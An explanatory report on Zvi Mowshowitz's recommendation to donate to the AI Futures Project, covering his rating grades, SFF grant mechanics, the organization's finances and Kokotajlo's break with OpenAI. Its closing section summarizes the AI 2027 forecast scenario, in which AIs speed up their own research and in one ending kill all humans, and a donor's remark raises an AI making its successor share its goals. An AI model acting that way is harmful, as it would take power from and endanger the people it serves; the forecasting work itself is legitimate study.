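# Zvi Mowshowitz's recommendation to fund the AI Futures Project

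## Mowshowitz, the AI Futures Project and the two donation guides

The AI Futures Project is a US nonprofit that forecasts how artificial intelligence will develop and change the world. Its executive director is Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher. In his November 2024 guide to charities, *The Big Nonprofits Post*, Zvi Mowshowitz (2024) gave the organization "High" confidence, the best of his three grades. He rated its need for money "Medium" and urged readers to donate. In his November 2025 guide, *The Big Nonprofits Post 2025*, Mowshowitz (2025) kept the High confidence rating but changed the funding rating to "None Right Now" because the organization had raised enough for the medium term.

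So Mowshowitz still thought as highly of the AI Futures Project as before, but he saw less use for additional donations. His recommendation to donate lasted about a year.

### Mowshowitz and the Survival and Flourishing Fund

Mowshowitz writes the blog *Don't Worry About the Vase*, which is mostly about AI. Anonymous donors pay him enough to do this full time. He calls their support essentially unconditional and says they share their opinions when he talks with them but never try to steer his decisions. Readers have to take his word for this, and they cannot check whether any donor has ties to a charity he lists. He discloses the conflicts he knows of. He sits on the board of CFAR, the Center for Applied Rationality, and says so in his entry for Lightcone Infrastructure, which has long-standing links to CFAR. He declared no conflict for the AI Futures Project, and in 2025 he counted it among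 the applications where he had none.

Much of what Mowshowitz knows about these charities comes from the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF), which advises wealthy funders, chiefly Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn, on grants. According to the EA Forum's reference entry *Survival and Flourishing*, the grants go mostly to existing charities and aim to improve the long-term future. SFF invites people, called recommenders, to read the applications in a grant round and estimate how much good extra money would do at each charity, given Tallinn's goals. A set procedure then turns the estimates into grants. Mowshowitz writes that Tallinn set the fund up this way largely so that he could truthfully tell people he did not control the decisions, and would not have to wonder whether everyone he met was trying to raise money from him.

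Mowshowitz served as a recommender in 2021, 2024 and 2025. In 2021 he struggled to find applications worth funding. Mowshowitz (2024) recounts in *Thoughts on the Survival and Flourishing Fund 2024 Round* that by 2024 the number of applications had more than doubled, their quality had risen, and nearly every applicant wanted to grow. He ended the round with more charities he liked than money to give them, so he wrote the first guide to point donors towards the organizations he had read about, many of which ordinary donors had never heard of.

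Mowshowitz says which priorities shaped his list. He gave most weight to work that might help prevent AI from killing everyone, and saw particular value in organizations that influence the policies of governments and AI companies. He marked down charities that recruit and train people for the field, partly because he expected other recommenders to favor them. He also thought artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI roughly as capable as people at most intellectual tasks, might arrive "scarily soon", followed by systems far beyond human ability. He thought funders who agreed should spend faster than they would have in 2021. Readers who think AGI is many decades away, or that it poses little danger, have much less reason to follow his ratings, and he tells them to fund what they believe in.

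### How the guides work

In each entry, Mowshowitz names the charity's focus and leader, grades its need for money and his own confidence, and comments in anything from a few sentences to several paragraphs. He sorts the charities by type of work and does not rank them. The AI Futures Project appears under non-technical research and education on AI, a category for groups that try to understand the risk of catastrophe from AI without mainly doing technical work or lobbying. In both years, he listed the project's focus as forecasting research first, governance research second and policy engagement third.

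High confidence means that Mowshowitz had enough information to be sure the organization was "at least a good pick". Medium and low confidence mean that he was less sure and that donors should do more research of their own. Even a low rating is praise, because most of the charities that applied to SFF in 2024 did not make the guide, even though the applicants had already been through some selection. He also warns that a lower grade often reflects only his lack of time, so a reader cannot tell from the grade alone how much of it reflects the charity's quality and how much reflects what he managed to find out.

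High is also a common grade. Of the ten organizations in the AI Futures Project's category in 2024, eight received High, one Medium and one Low. Mowshowitz also gave High to his own blog and to Balsa Research, a small nonprofit he runs that seeks the repeal of the Jones Act, a US shipping law. The grade alone did little to distinguish the AI Futures Project from others on the list; his written comments did more. A High grade also does not mean that an organization is his first choice. In 2025 his top pick in any category was Lightcone Infrastructure, which maintains the discussion site LessWrong and a conference venue in Berkeley.

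The guides omit negative reviews by design. Mowshowitz left out charities that asked him to, charities he did not know well enough, and, as he explained in 2025, charities he considered a poor use of additional money even within their own field. He also left out a charity when he expected that his full opinion would not help it. He says that absence from the list is not a verdict, and readers could hardly treat it as one when there are so many possible reasons for it. But this also means readers cannot tell from the guides how often he looked closely at a charity and was unimpressed.

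The funding grades have rough dollar thresholds, which stayed the same in both years:

| Funding needed | What Mowshowitz means by it |
|---|---|
| Low | Less than about $250,000 would probably cover the need |
| Medium | Between about $250,000 and $2 million could plausibly cover it |
| High | The charity could probably make good use of more than about $2 million |

The Medium grade in 2024 implied that the AI Futures Project could use at least a few hundred thousand dollars, and perhaps as much as $2 million. "None Right Now" is not one of the three grades. Mowshowitz had already used it in 2024 for a project on AI and psychological manipulation. He expected that project to need money again later, and listed it so that donors would remember it. He cautions that the figures may be out of date by the time anyone reads them, and advises large donors to ask the charity first. In 2025 he added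 that donors should not worry too much about giving a charity modestly more than it needs, because relief from fundraising also has some value.

By his own account, Mowshowitz did not look very carefully at most of the charities in the 2024 round. Recommenders had well over 100 to assess, and he compares the work to blitz chess. For most, he read the application once, glanced at some of the linked documents, and decided that the charity was unlikely to reach his bar. For others, he wrote to people who knew the applicants, or spent 30 to 60 minutes on the phone with them. SFF had split its twelve recommenders into three groups and put him in one of the small ones, so he could compare notes with only two others. Something on the order of $1 million depended on his choices alone.

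Under that pressure he relied on signals that are hard to fake. He felt surest when someone he trusted was running a project or vouching for it, or when the applicants had done something impressive that he could verify himself. He asks in his post whether this favors insiders over outsiders, answers "Oh, hell yes", and says he tried to correct for it but probably did not correct enough. That bias is relevant to the AI Futures Project because its leader was already well known among people who worry about AI risk. Donors can learn a good deal about the people and their earlier work from a judgment formed this way, but much less about budgets or management, which take longer to examine.

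Mowshowitz's advice on using such ratings depends on the size of the gift. He thinks people giving an amount that is large for them should do research to match, while those giving a small amount, or who would give nothing if they had to investigate first, should accept an imperfect choice. He also thinks the best gifts are often ones only that donor can make, to people whose quality the donor knows and the big funders do not. Charities whose merits are obvious to everyone probably already have funding. By that standard, the AI Futures Project, which has a famous founder, was not the most neglected opportunity on his list.

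### Kokotajlo and his organization

Kokotajlo trained as a philosopher and earned a master's degree at the University of North Carolina at Chapel Hill. He made his name as a forecaster with an August 2021 blog post, "What 2026 Looks Like", which described how he expected AI to develop from 2022 to 2026.

This is forecasting by scenario. A conventional forecaster assigns a probability to a single question, such as whether an AI will win a certain contest by a certain year. A scenario writer describes a continuous history of the future, in which each event has to follow from the ones before. This forces the writer to be specific and to work out how separate trends affect each other, such as how better chips lead to better models and how governments respond once they notice. It also makes the forecast as a whole very unlikely to come true. If a story has ten steps and each has an 80 percent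 chance of following from the last, the chance that all ten happen is about 11 percent. Readers therefore do better to judge a scenario by whether it got the broad course of events right than by whether every detail came true.

A scenario's dates may also differ from its author's median forecast, the date the author thinks is as likely to be too early as too late. *Introducing AI 2027* (2025), the Astral Codex Ten post that presented the organization's best-known scenario, says that Kokotajlo's median for an explosive speed-up in AI progress had moved to 2028 by the time of publication. The team left the story in 2027 because he still considered that the most likely single year.

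The blogger Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten, thinks Kokotajlo's 2021 post reads like a somewhat garbled but basically reasonable history of the following years, which is remarkable for something written more than a year before ChatGPT came out. Alexander lists three errors. Two were events that Kokotajlo predicted correctly but placed too late. He expected the United States to restrict chip exports to China in mid-2024 and AI to beat people at the board game Diplomacy in 2025, and both happened in late 2022. Kokotajlo also predicted a rise in AI-written propaganda that had not appeared.

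Alexander was not a neutral judge, since he had been volunteering for the AI Futures Project since October 2024 and was introducing its new work. He also wrote in April 2025, before the forecast period had ended. But his list of errors is specific enough to check, and the dates of the chip controls and the Diplomacy result are public record. The list is weaker evidence of how many of the post's other claims came true, because he picked out only a few.

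OpenAI hired Kokotajlo in 2022, and he worked there as a governance researcher on scenario planning, according to the AI Futures Project. The job limited what he could say in public. He had promised a sequel to the 2021 post that would cover 2027 and beyond, but it did not appear while he was at the company. He left in 2024, publicly breaking with OpenAI over its conduct, and started the AI Futures Project to write the sequel.

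Work on the new scenario began that summer. The nonprofit also dates from 2024, and its first tax return is available on Siviq, a website that republishes the annual filings of US charities. The return lists the organization as Artificial Intelligence Forecasting Inc, with an address in Berkeley, California. The organization later changed its legal name to AI Futures Project Inc but kept the same tax number, so donors who find either name in a database have found the same charity. It has 501(c)(3) status, the US tax category for charities, so gifts to it are generally deductible.

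The organization gave its purpose on the return as "Advancing AI Safety". According to a longer description, the staff set out to produce forecasts from trend lines, detailed spreadsheets, industry rumors, conversations with experts and tabletop exercises, which are role-playing games lasting several hours in which players act as governments, companies or AI systems. The forecasts would cover computing power and test scores, but also what AI does in the economy, how countries react, how fast AI progress accelerates once AI itself contributes to it, and whether the systems end up pursuing the goals their makers intended. The return lists five people: Kokotajlo as executive director, Jonas Vollmer as chief operating officer, and Eli Lifland, Thomas Larsen and Romeo Dean as researchers. Lifland, whom Mowshowitz names beside Kokotajlo in both guides, had a strong record in forecasting competitions.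 Larsen had run the Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group.

When Mowshowitz published his first guide, the organization was only months old and AI 2027 was more than four months away. He first listed the organization as "The Scenario Project", and a reader who wanted to donate commented that they could find no trace of it on the web. Mowshowitz later corrected the name, left a note about the error, and told donors to contact Vollmer or Lifland. He was already printing each leader's name, partly because, he explains, charities' names are so easy to mix up.

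## The case for donating in 2024 and how it changed in 2025

For his second guide, Mowshowitz edited his old entry on the AI Futures Project and kept most of the wording.

| | November 2024 | November 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Need for money | Medium | None Right Now |
| Standing among applications | The one he was most eager to fund | The one he was most eager to fund in the 2024 round, leaving aside those where he had a conflict of interest |
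| Tabletop exercise | Played it at a conference, The Curve | Had since played several more times |
| Kokotajlo's exit from OpenAI | A "super strong" case for retroactive funding | The same |
| Results so far | None mentioned | "already paid off big" |
| Appeal to donors | "We need to back his play" | No appeal, and a note that the organization is "comfortably funded" |
| How to give | Contact Vollmer or Lifland | Use the donation site Every.org or contact Vollmer |

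In 2024, Mowshowitz described several applications as "shut up and take my money" cases, slang for being eager to buy, and ranked the AI Futures Project first among them. A year later, he limited the claim to applications where he had no conflict of interest. He did not explain the change, but the reason is probably Lightcone Infrastructure, his top pick that year, where he had a conflict. The 2025 guide repeated the 2024 ranking without saying how the AI Futures Project compared with the applications he read in 2025, though he thought that round had even more good ones.

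He also cut the words "I like it going forward". He still called the organization an excellent pick, but more of the entry now covered what Kokotajlo and his team had already done.

### The team and the exercise

Mowshowitz decided based on the application, before he had played the exercise. He does not say what in the application persuaded him, or how forecasts would make a catastrophe less likely. He comes closer to explaining this when he discusses other charities. In recommending Palisade Research, which builds demonstrations of what AI systems can do, he says that people in national security who do not follow AI closely need examples that are as concrete as possible. In his entry for Convergence Analysis, a group that does scenario planning, he says it is highly valuable to have concrete scenarios to consider and compare. He adds that it is not clear who else is doing such work, which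 is odd because he recommends the AI Futures Project a few entries earlier in the same guide. A detailed scenario could plausibly help an official in the same way as a demonstration, by providing something definite to question and plan around.

Mowshowitz gave donors less help with costs for the AI Futures Project than for some other charities. He put Lightcone's yearly cost at about $3 million, told readers who liked Rob Miles's videos on AI safety to check that they were happy with the cost per view, and thought only one of Convergence Analysis's three programs was worth funding. For the AI Futures Project, he gave only a Medium grade, with no budget, estimate of cost-effectiveness or account of what an extra $100,000 would buy. Donors who mainly valued the exercise could instead fund Intelligence Rising, which runs a similar game. Mowshowitz gave both High confidence and did not say which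 would make better use of a donation.

The benefit per dollar would have been hard to estimate because the organization had not yet published its main work, and even in 2025 it had not settled on a plan. On its page on Manifund, a website where projects ask for donations, the AI Futures Project (2025) named four likely priorities for the second half of that year and gave each a 50 to 75 percent chance of becoming one. It told donors that they would be betting on the team and on broad types of work, not on any specific activity. An estimate would have required guessing what the staff would do, who would pay attention and whether that would change any decision. Trusting the team instead is reasonable for a small gift, but less so for a large one.

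The exercise is the only direct experience of the organization's work that Mowshowitz mentions in the 2024 entry. He played it at The Curve, joined the discussions around it and came away more confident. He then played several more times, which is some evidence of quality, since he is short of time and would probably have stopped if he had found it shallow. But he had already decided that he liked the project and already thought AGI might come soon, so donors would learn more from the reaction of a player who arrived doubtful. He also gives no example of a player who made better decisions afterwards, and people can enjoy a game and learn from it without doing so.

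### Rewarding Kokotajlo's break with OpenAI

Retroactive funding means giving someone money for what they have already done. Mowshowitz thought Kokotajlo deserved it because he had left OpenAI and given up what looked to be most of his net worth to keep his right to speak. According to Mowshowitz, this allowed other people at OpenAI to speak up as well.

The dispute was about OpenAI's non-disparagement agreements, which required departing employees to promise not to criticize the company. Those who refused stood to lose equity they had already earned, and Kokotajlo refused. In May 2024, after press reports about the agreements, OpenAI said it would not take back anyone's earned equity, whether or not they had signed, and it released most former employees from the promise. The reports covered Kokotajlo's refusal, so Mowshowitz has good grounds for giving him some of the credit, though the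 journalists and the public reaction deserve some too.

Kokotajlo therefore seems to have risked the money without losing it. Neel Nanda, an AI safety researcher who donated through the AI Futures Project's Manifund page, describes him as a whistleblower "who tried to walk away from large amounts of money". Nanda's wording is more precise than Mowshowitz's, which could leave readers thinking that Kokotajlo ended up much poorer. Mowshowitz repeated his sentence unchanged in 2025.

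This matters if the reward is meant to make up for a loss, because Kokotajlo probably lost little. It matters less if donors want to encourage other people to take similar risks, because he was willing to take the loss when he could not know that OpenAI would back down. Mowshowitz seems to have encouragement in mind, since he says in the second guide that he would like to see "a tradition and expectation" of rewarding people who make big contributions. An employee deciding whether to speak out may be braver after seeing that donors looked after the last person who did.

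A gift to the AI Futures Project is an indirect way to do this. The money pays for a whole team, and Kokotajlo benefits mainly by getting to work on the project he chose. Mowshowitz also recommends unconditional grants to individuals, especially as a reward for past work, and such a grant would send other employees a clearer signal.

His second reason for looking at the past fits a nonprofit better. He thinks donors should give people who have done exceptional work "a bunch more rope" than the expected value of their next project would justify, and should not make them prove their cost-effectiveness again every year. If someone has earned a donor's trust, he writes, the donor should presume that they had reasons for choosing their next project, though the donor may disagree with those reasons. This explains why he was comfortable recommending the organization without an estimate. But Kokotajlo's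 refusal to sign is evidence of his integrity and only weak evidence of his forecasting ability. His 2021 scenario is much better evidence of that ability, and Mowshowitz does not mention it in either entry.

A reader commenting on the 2024 guide questioned the value of the OpenAI episode, asking what Kokotajlo or anyone else had revealed in the six months since the agreements ended, apart from the fact that they had existed. No reply appears under the comment, but Mowshowitz's entry partly answers it by presenting the organization as Kokotajlo's way of speaking up "based on what he knows". However, a forecast that draws on an insider's understanding is different from a disclosure about a company's conduct. Donors therefore had little reason to give to this project if they hoped for disclosures, but more if they wanted a well-informed forecaster to be able to criticize OpenAI freely, even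 if he had no secrets to tell.

### Influence and the need for money

Mowshowitz's one new argument in the 2025 entry is that Kokotajlo's choice had worked. He writes that the Vice President and many others read AI 2027 and took it seriously, and that the scenario "greatly informed the conversation". He believes public discussion of AI is much better as a result. Readers can look for evidence about who read the scenario, but the claim that it improved the discussion is his own judgment, and he offers no measure of what people thought before and after. Someone who thinks the scenario's dates were far too early could agree that it was influential and count that against it.

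The success is also weak evidence of what donors achieved by following his advice in 2024. The scenario was already well under way when the first guide came out, so new donations could have helped only to finish and publicize it.

Mowshowitz credits the organization's comfortable finances in 2025 to private donations and a recent SFF grant. He was an SFF recommender that year and may have helped secure the grant, so it is not a fully independent endorsement.

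His "None Right Now" grade is in some tension with his advice on giving. He tells donors not to think only on the margin, meaning only about what one more dollar would do. Suppose two charities each run an excellent program and a mediocre one, but have enough money for only one. The first pays for its excellent program and asks donors to fund the mediocre one. The second does the reverse, so its excellent program will close unless donors step in. A donor who looks only at the next dollar will choose the second charity, rewarding it for putting its best work at risk. In 2025, Mowshowitz put this more strongly, writing that donors who always insist on being the "funder of last resort", giving only when a key project or the whole charity would otherwise be in trouble, are "defecting", a game theory term for taking advantage of other people's cooperation.

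By that reasoning, a donor should not rule out the AI Futures Project just because other people had already funded it. Mowshowitz does not quite rule it out either, since he still calls the case for retroactive funding super strong and tells readers how to donate. This is consistent with his grade if the grade measures only whether the organization lacked money. He does not say how a donor should weigh rewarding a well-funded charity against giving to a good one that is short of funds, which was the choice his readers faced in 2025. However, he removed the appeal, which suggests that he would usually have sent the money elsewhere.

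The organization's fundraising also fits his warning that obvious choices tend to get funded anyway, since it had the money within a year of his first guide. Early donors may still have helped by letting the staff plan sooner or by showing larger funders that the project had support. But they may also have paid for work that someone else would have funded a few months later, and Mowshowitz does not estimate how likely that was.

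### Two other donors

Nanda and Austin Chen, a co-founder of Manifund, explained their donations on the AI Futures Project's Manifund page. Both wrote after AI 2027 came out in April 2025, so unlike Mowshowitz in his first entry, they could judge the finished work.

Nanda found the scenario "scarily plausible", although AI advances in it substantially faster than he expects. He says it made his thinking more concrete and drew his attention to questions such as whether an AI would try to make its successor share its goals. The public response was much better than he had expected. He thought the team's record, the success of AI 2027 and Kokotajlo's reputation gave the team a plausible chance of getting policymakers' attention, but he would have been much more optimistic if it had hired someone with substantial experience in policy or lobbying.

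Chen was less impressed at first. He had seen an early version of AI 2027 and thought too many people had worked on the writing and site design. The team fixed this by the launch, and he praises them for sharing a rough draft and then improving it. He was betting largely on the people, whom he calls some of the most accomplished in AI safety. But he doubted that the organization should hire more researchers, because it already had plenty and relied on outsiders for writing, web design and podcasts. He also thought the exercise was expensive to run, because he believed each session needed an expert in the room, and he suggested an online version or a board game. Vollmer replied that both were possible projects for the team.

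Mowshowitz raises none of these concerns in either entry, though they would have been useful to a donor. All three men were mainly backing the team's judgment and already took the risks from advanced AI seriously. Chen also mentions that people in his circles had been excited about the project for some time. The three men's agreement is therefore weaker evidence than three separate investigations would be.

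The two donors also gave little money. Nanda calls his gift a token donation. He is a Manifund regrantor, meaning he directs money to projects he chooses, and he did not think he had an advantage over other funders on this one. Chen gave a small amount too. He expected large funders such as SFF and Open Philanthropy to provide plenty, but he thought independent donations were still useful because they diversified the organization's income. This is a more modest case for giving than Mowshowitz's "We need to back his play", and it holds up better now that the organization has raised so much elsewhere.

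### No new guide in 2026

Mowshowitz did not publish a third guide in 2026. He explained in *Giving Tuesday* on December 1 that he had not had time to update the list (Mowshowitz, 2026). Instead, he offered a fundraising letter for Balsa Research and a shorter account of his top picks and other charitable work, with a focus on Lightcone Commons.

Lightcone Commons, a funding platform run by Lightcone Infrastructure, addresses the problem behind Mowshowitz's complaint about funders of last resort. When several funders like a project, each would prefer that the others pay, because that leaves it more money for causes only it cares about. The platform splits the cost among them in proportion to how much each is giving in that round. If one funder is giving $3 million and another $1 million, and both want to support a $400,000 project, the first pays $300,000 and the second $100,000.

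The November 2025 guide therefore has the latest grades in the series. In it, Mowshowitz said he had somewhat less confidence in charities he had last investigated in 2024 and heard nothing about since, only because his information was old. Anyone using the 2025 entry in December 2026 has the same reason for caution, especially about the funding grade, which he limited to "Right Now".

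## How the organization is funded and how large it is

Over three grant rounds, SFF recommended $3.845 million of Jaan Tallinn's money for the AI Futures Project, including $500,000 that depended on other donors also giving.

### How SFF divides the money

SFF calls its method the S-process, short for "simulation process". Recommenders use curves to estimate how quickly the benefit of an extra dollar shrinks as a charity receives more. In the 2021 round, they set each curve by choosing the value of the first dollar, the amount beyond which more money would be useless, and the shape in between. Suppose a recommender values a charity's first dollar at 10 and thinks it could use up to $400,000. If the value falls in a straight line, the next dollar is worth 5 once the charity has $200,000. The recommender would then rather fund any other charity whose next dollar is worth more than 5.

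Tallinn draws similar curves for the recommenders, to show how far he wants to defer to each one. The software then hands out his budget in small steps ($1,000 each in 2021). At each step it picks the recommender whose judgment Tallinn values most at that point, and gives the money to the charity that the recommender values most. Recommenders discuss the applications and revise their curves during the round. In 2024 and 2025, Tallinn could also adjust the final amounts.

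One enthusiastic recommender can therefore win a charity a large grant even if nobody else would fund it. The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) intends this, and warns in its *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025) that its grants do not represent the group's average opinion. Some of the money follows the average, because SFF adds a simulated recommender that gives equal weight to every recommender's curves.

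In both 2024 and 2025, the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) had six recommenders on its Main Track and three each on its Freedom and Fairness Tracks. SFF says the Freedom Track is concerned with preventing AI from concentrating authority in governments, companies or elsewhere, and with supporting uses of AI that make people freer. But recommenders on every track could fund any eligible charity, and in 2025 they often funded charities outside their track's theme.

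Charities can also get money before a round ends. According to the Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF’s Speculation Grants Program*, about 40 people called speculators have budgets for quick grants, which SFF later subtracts from the charity's recommendation. A charity that gets $100,000 early and is then recommended for $300,000 receives another $200,000. If the recommendation is smaller than the early grant, the charity keeps the grant. Nearly all applicants that recommenders assess have received an early grant, since it guarantees them a place in the round.

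In 2025, the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) began offering part of its money as matching pledges, which Tallinn pays only as other donors give. Applicants choose the matching rate and the deadline, and under SFF's *Matching grants for fundraising outside of the S-Process*, they can also exclude particular donors from the match. The software favors applicants who accept such a pledge, because it counts the outside donations they would have to raise.

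### The three grants

The 2025 grant, which followed the release of AI 2027, was four times as large as the one before.

| | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main Track | $71,000 | $1,530,000 | No breakdown |
| Freedom Track | $352,000 | $361,000 | No breakdown |
| Fairness Track | $0 | $0 | No breakdown |
| Averaged recommender | $82,000 | $144,000 | No breakdown |
| **Total** | **$505,000** | **$2,035,000** | **$1,305,000** |
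| Speculation grant, included in the total | $190,000 | $95,000 | No figure |
| Matching pledge, included in the total | None | $500,000 | None |

The Freedom Track, which included Mowshowitz, provided about 70 percent of the 2024 money. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2024 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2024) shows that this was the track's second-largest recommendation, $1,000 below the largest. The Main Track had more than three times as much to give that year but contributed $71,000. The organization therefore owed most of its first SFF grant to the Freedom Track's three members, which fits Mowshowitz's remark that it was the application he was most eager to fund. SFF paid this grant through Epistea, a Czech charity, and assigned the later ones directly to the AI Futures Project.

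A year later the Main Track provided three-quarters of the money, and the total was the largest in SFF's table for the round. The Freedom Track gave about as much as before, although its total recommendations had grown from $3.29 million to $13.99 million, and ten other applicants got more from it. Its members may have liked the organization as much as before but seen less need for their money once the Main Track was giving so much. Either way, support had spread well beyond Mowshowitz's small group, since the Main Track and the averaged recommender would have provided about $1.67 million without that group.

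Mowshowitz's own share cannot be isolated because SFF publishes totals for tracks, not individuals. Dividing a track's total by three would not give his share, since Tallinn can defer to some recommenders more than others. Based on the track totals, Mowshowitz directly allocated at most $352,000 in 2024 and $361,000 in 2025. He also had a one-twelfth weight in the averaged recommender and may have persuaded others in discussion. SFF allows recommenders to publish their own estimates, so he could clarify his share.

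Mowshowitz may also have approved speculation funding for the AI Futures Project. SFF named him among its speculators in February 2025, but its tables don't show who approved each speculation grant. The project received $190,000 in speculation funding in 2024, an unusually large amount when many applicants got $10,000 or $20,000, so at least one speculator evidently thought highly of it before the round was over.

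For 2026, the Survival and Flourishing Fund lists $1,305,000 from Tallinn for the AI Futures Project, with no matching condition. Many other charities in that round also received money from Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, but the AI Futures Project did not.

### Why it needed no more money in late 2025

In September 2025, the AI Futures Project announced a grant of $1.44 million from SFF, which looks smaller than the $2,035,000 in SFF's table. The figures agree once the matching pledge, which the organization had yet to earn, and the speculation grant are taken out:

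$2,035,000 − $500,000 − $95,000 = $1,440,000

The organization had also raised $3.05 million from private donors, for a total of $4.49 million. Earlier that year it had asked for between $1.9 million and $4.7 million to fund its work through the end of 2026. The low figure would fund the existing team, and the high one would also pay for up to five new people. If hiring explains the whole difference, each new person would cost about $560,000 over about 20 months, or a little more than $300,000 a year including overheads.

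By September the organization was only $210,000 short of its most ambitious budget. Tallinn had promised to match donations dollar for dollar, so $105,000 from other donors would have closed the gap. This explains Mowshowitz's "None Right Now" grade two months later.

The match ran until June 30, 2026, so Tallinn could still have matched each dollar that a reader of the second guide gave, unless earlier donors had used up the pledge. The AI Futures Project would have benefited, but the donor would not necessarily have doubled the total going to good causes, because Tallinn might otherwise have given the matching dollar to another charity.

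SFF's recommenders also saw little use for more money at the AI Futures Project. After each round, SFF runs its software again with a larger imaginary budget to show other donors where further gifts might go. In the Survival and Flourishing Fund's *Further Funding Opportunities Based on the SFF-2025 S-Process Round* (2025), the AI Futures Project would have received $20,000 of an extra $5 million, and $220,000 of an extra $15 million. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, would have received $1.21 million of the extra $15 million.

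The same exercise a year earlier is harder to reconcile with Mowshowitz's advice at the time to donate. In the Survival and Flourishing Fund's *Further Funding Opportunities Based on the SFF-2024 S-Process Round* (2024), the organization would have received none of an extra $5 million and only $80,000 of an extra $10 million. These results combine the views of all twelve recommenders, weighted by Tallinn's trust in them, and most of the twelve were probably less keen than Mowshowitz. Donors who trusted the panel as a whole would have looked elsewhere first, though anyone who trusted Mowshowitz in particular still had a reason to give.

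SFF published amounts under $100,000 only if they were at least a tenth of the charity's basic request, so the $80,000 also means that the organization probably asked for no more than about $850,000. SFF had already recommended $505,000, which left a gap of at most about $345,000, near the bottom of the range Mowshowitz called Medium. The organization may have had good uses for more than it requested, but on these figures the gap his 2024 readers were helping to fill was fairly small.

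### Dependence on a few donors

The AI Futures Project says its money comes mainly from SFF and "a major individual donor", whom it does not name, with smaller gifts and grants making up the rest. Its SFF grants are all from Tallinn, so two people seem to provide most of its budget.

SFF gives all its grants to the organization as general support, so the money is not tied to a particular project or conclusion. Tallinn also takes advice from recommenders on which charities to fund, but he helps choose the recommenders, decides how much to defer to each, and can make grants that the process did not endorse. The arrangement makes it less likely, though still possible, that he will reward or punish a particular forecast.

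Having to reapply for funding each round creates a subtler pressure. Tallinn and many of the recommenders worry about catastrophe from AI, so a forecasting group that came to think the danger was remote might expect less money from them. There is no sign that either major donor has tried to influence a forecast, but staff could feel this pressure anyway. Separately, readers cannot check whether the unnamed donor has a financial stake in AI companies.

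This dependence on two donors also makes the budget fragile. Tallinn's 2026 grant was 36 percent smaller than the 2025 total, or 15 percent smaller excluding the matching pledge. A large cut by either donor would be hard to make up with small gifts. Small donors can still reduce the dependence a little. Austin Chen gave for that reason, and SFF designed its matching pledges partly for the same purpose.

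A related concern is that Scott Alexander, later a co-author of AI 2027, was a Main Track recommender in the second half of 2024, around the time he began volunteering for the organization. In the 2021 round, recommenders declared conflicts of interest at the start and voted on them. Those with a conflict could answer questions about the charity but could not fund it or join the rest of the discussion. SFF did not say in its 2024 announcement whether Alexander recused himself. Little money was at stake, since all six Main Track recommenders together gave only $71,000.

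The question matters more for 2026. The wiki entry *Survival and Flourishing Fund* quotes Alexander as saying that he would help evaluate applications that year. He had by then co-written the organization's best-known work, so if he did help, donors would have good reason to ask whether he recused himself from evaluating it. Even if he recused himself, the organization could have received a large grant, because one other enthusiastic recommender is enough in the S-process.

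SFF scores speculation grants after each round and gives bigger budgets to speculators whose grants score well. If a speculator is also a recommender, SFF leaves out that person's own estimates when scoring their grants, so they cannot increase their budget by praising their own choices. The rule does not stop them from recommending more money for the same charity.

### Staff and accounts

The AI Futures Project is small. It named five staff on its 2025 fundraising page and seven on its website in December 2026. By then, Brendan Halstead had joined as a researcher, Lauren Mangla as managing director and Nicole Sanna as chief of staff. Jonas Vollmer, whom Mowshowitz had told donors to contact, was no longer on the list.

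The organization had asked for money mainly to hire researchers, but two of the three new hires work on operations and communications. Chen had argued for a similar shift, though toward content production. If each hire cost what the 2025 budget implies, the organization would need about $3.6 million in total, well below the $4.49 million it had raised. This estimate is rough, since the new hires may have cost less than researchers or started later. But it suggests that some of the money could have lasted beyond 2026, even without SFF's latest grant.

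The accounts for 2024 come from the organization's first tax return, filed under tax number 99-4320292, which Vollmer signed in November 2025. Siviq reproduces the individual entries:

| 2024 | Amount |
|---|---|
| Revenue | $760,281 |
| Spending | $226,188 |
| of which pay, benefits and payroll taxes | $184,661 |
| Assets at the end of the year, all cash | $534,664 |
| Debts at the end of the year | $571 |

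All the revenue came from donations except $2,400 for a scenario workshop and $310 in other income. Even if all of SFF's $505,000 had arrived by December, a third of the donations must have come from other donors. The organization ended the year with more than twice as much cash as it had spent, though it had existed for only part of the year and was about to grow. It was in no danger of closing when Mowshowitz appealed for donations that November.

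Parts of the return are unreliable. The organization reported no employees and no pay for its five officers, who it said worked a combined 35 hours a week, but it also reported spending $154,439 on pay for officers, directors and key employees. It answered "no" to having a whistleblower policy, then described one in an attached note. These look like filing mistakes, and they cast some doubt on its answer that it had no written conflict-of-interest policy. The accounts were also unaudited, so a large donor should ask the organization about such policies directly.

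The 2024 return also predates SFF's two largest grants and the $3.05 million from private donors. The 2025 and 2026 returns will be much more useful for judging what the organization costs to run.

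## What the organization produced

The AI Futures Project published its first major work, the scenario AI 2027, on April 3, 2025. It has since rebuilt its forecasting model, revised its dates several times and, in 2026, moved further into policy. It also published at least 25 blog posts between May 2025 and mid-November 2026, on subjects ranging from the European Union's code of practice for AI to Chinese chipmaking.

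### AI 2027

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) predicts that superhuman AI will have a bigger impact over the next decade than the Industrial Revolution, and describes one way that could happen. Kokotajlo, Lifland, Larsen and Dean worked out the content, and Scott Alexander rewrote it in a livelier style. They wrote the story one period at a time until they reached an ending, then scrapped it and started again. They drew on data trends, Kokotajlo's experience at OpenAI, more than a dozen tabletop exercises and comments from hundreds of reviewers. On its *About Us* page, the AI Futures Project thanks Mowshowitz, who later praised the work, as one of the reviewers.

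In the story, AI agents improve gradually through 2025 and 2026. In 2027 they become good enough at programming to speed up AI research, and each generation helps build a better one faster. According to Astral Codex Ten's summary of the plot, this leads to superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, by early 2028. The US government draws the AI companies closer, China steals the leading American model, and both countries cut corners on safety to stay ahead.

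AI 2027 has two endings. In the "race" ending, the AIs kill all humans by mid-2030. The team finished this one first, then wrote a "slowdown" ending to show a more hopeful outcome from roughly the same premises. Even the good outcome worries Scott Alexander, who expects that if the AIs do follow human intentions, fewer than a hundred tech executives and government officials will by default hold most of the power.

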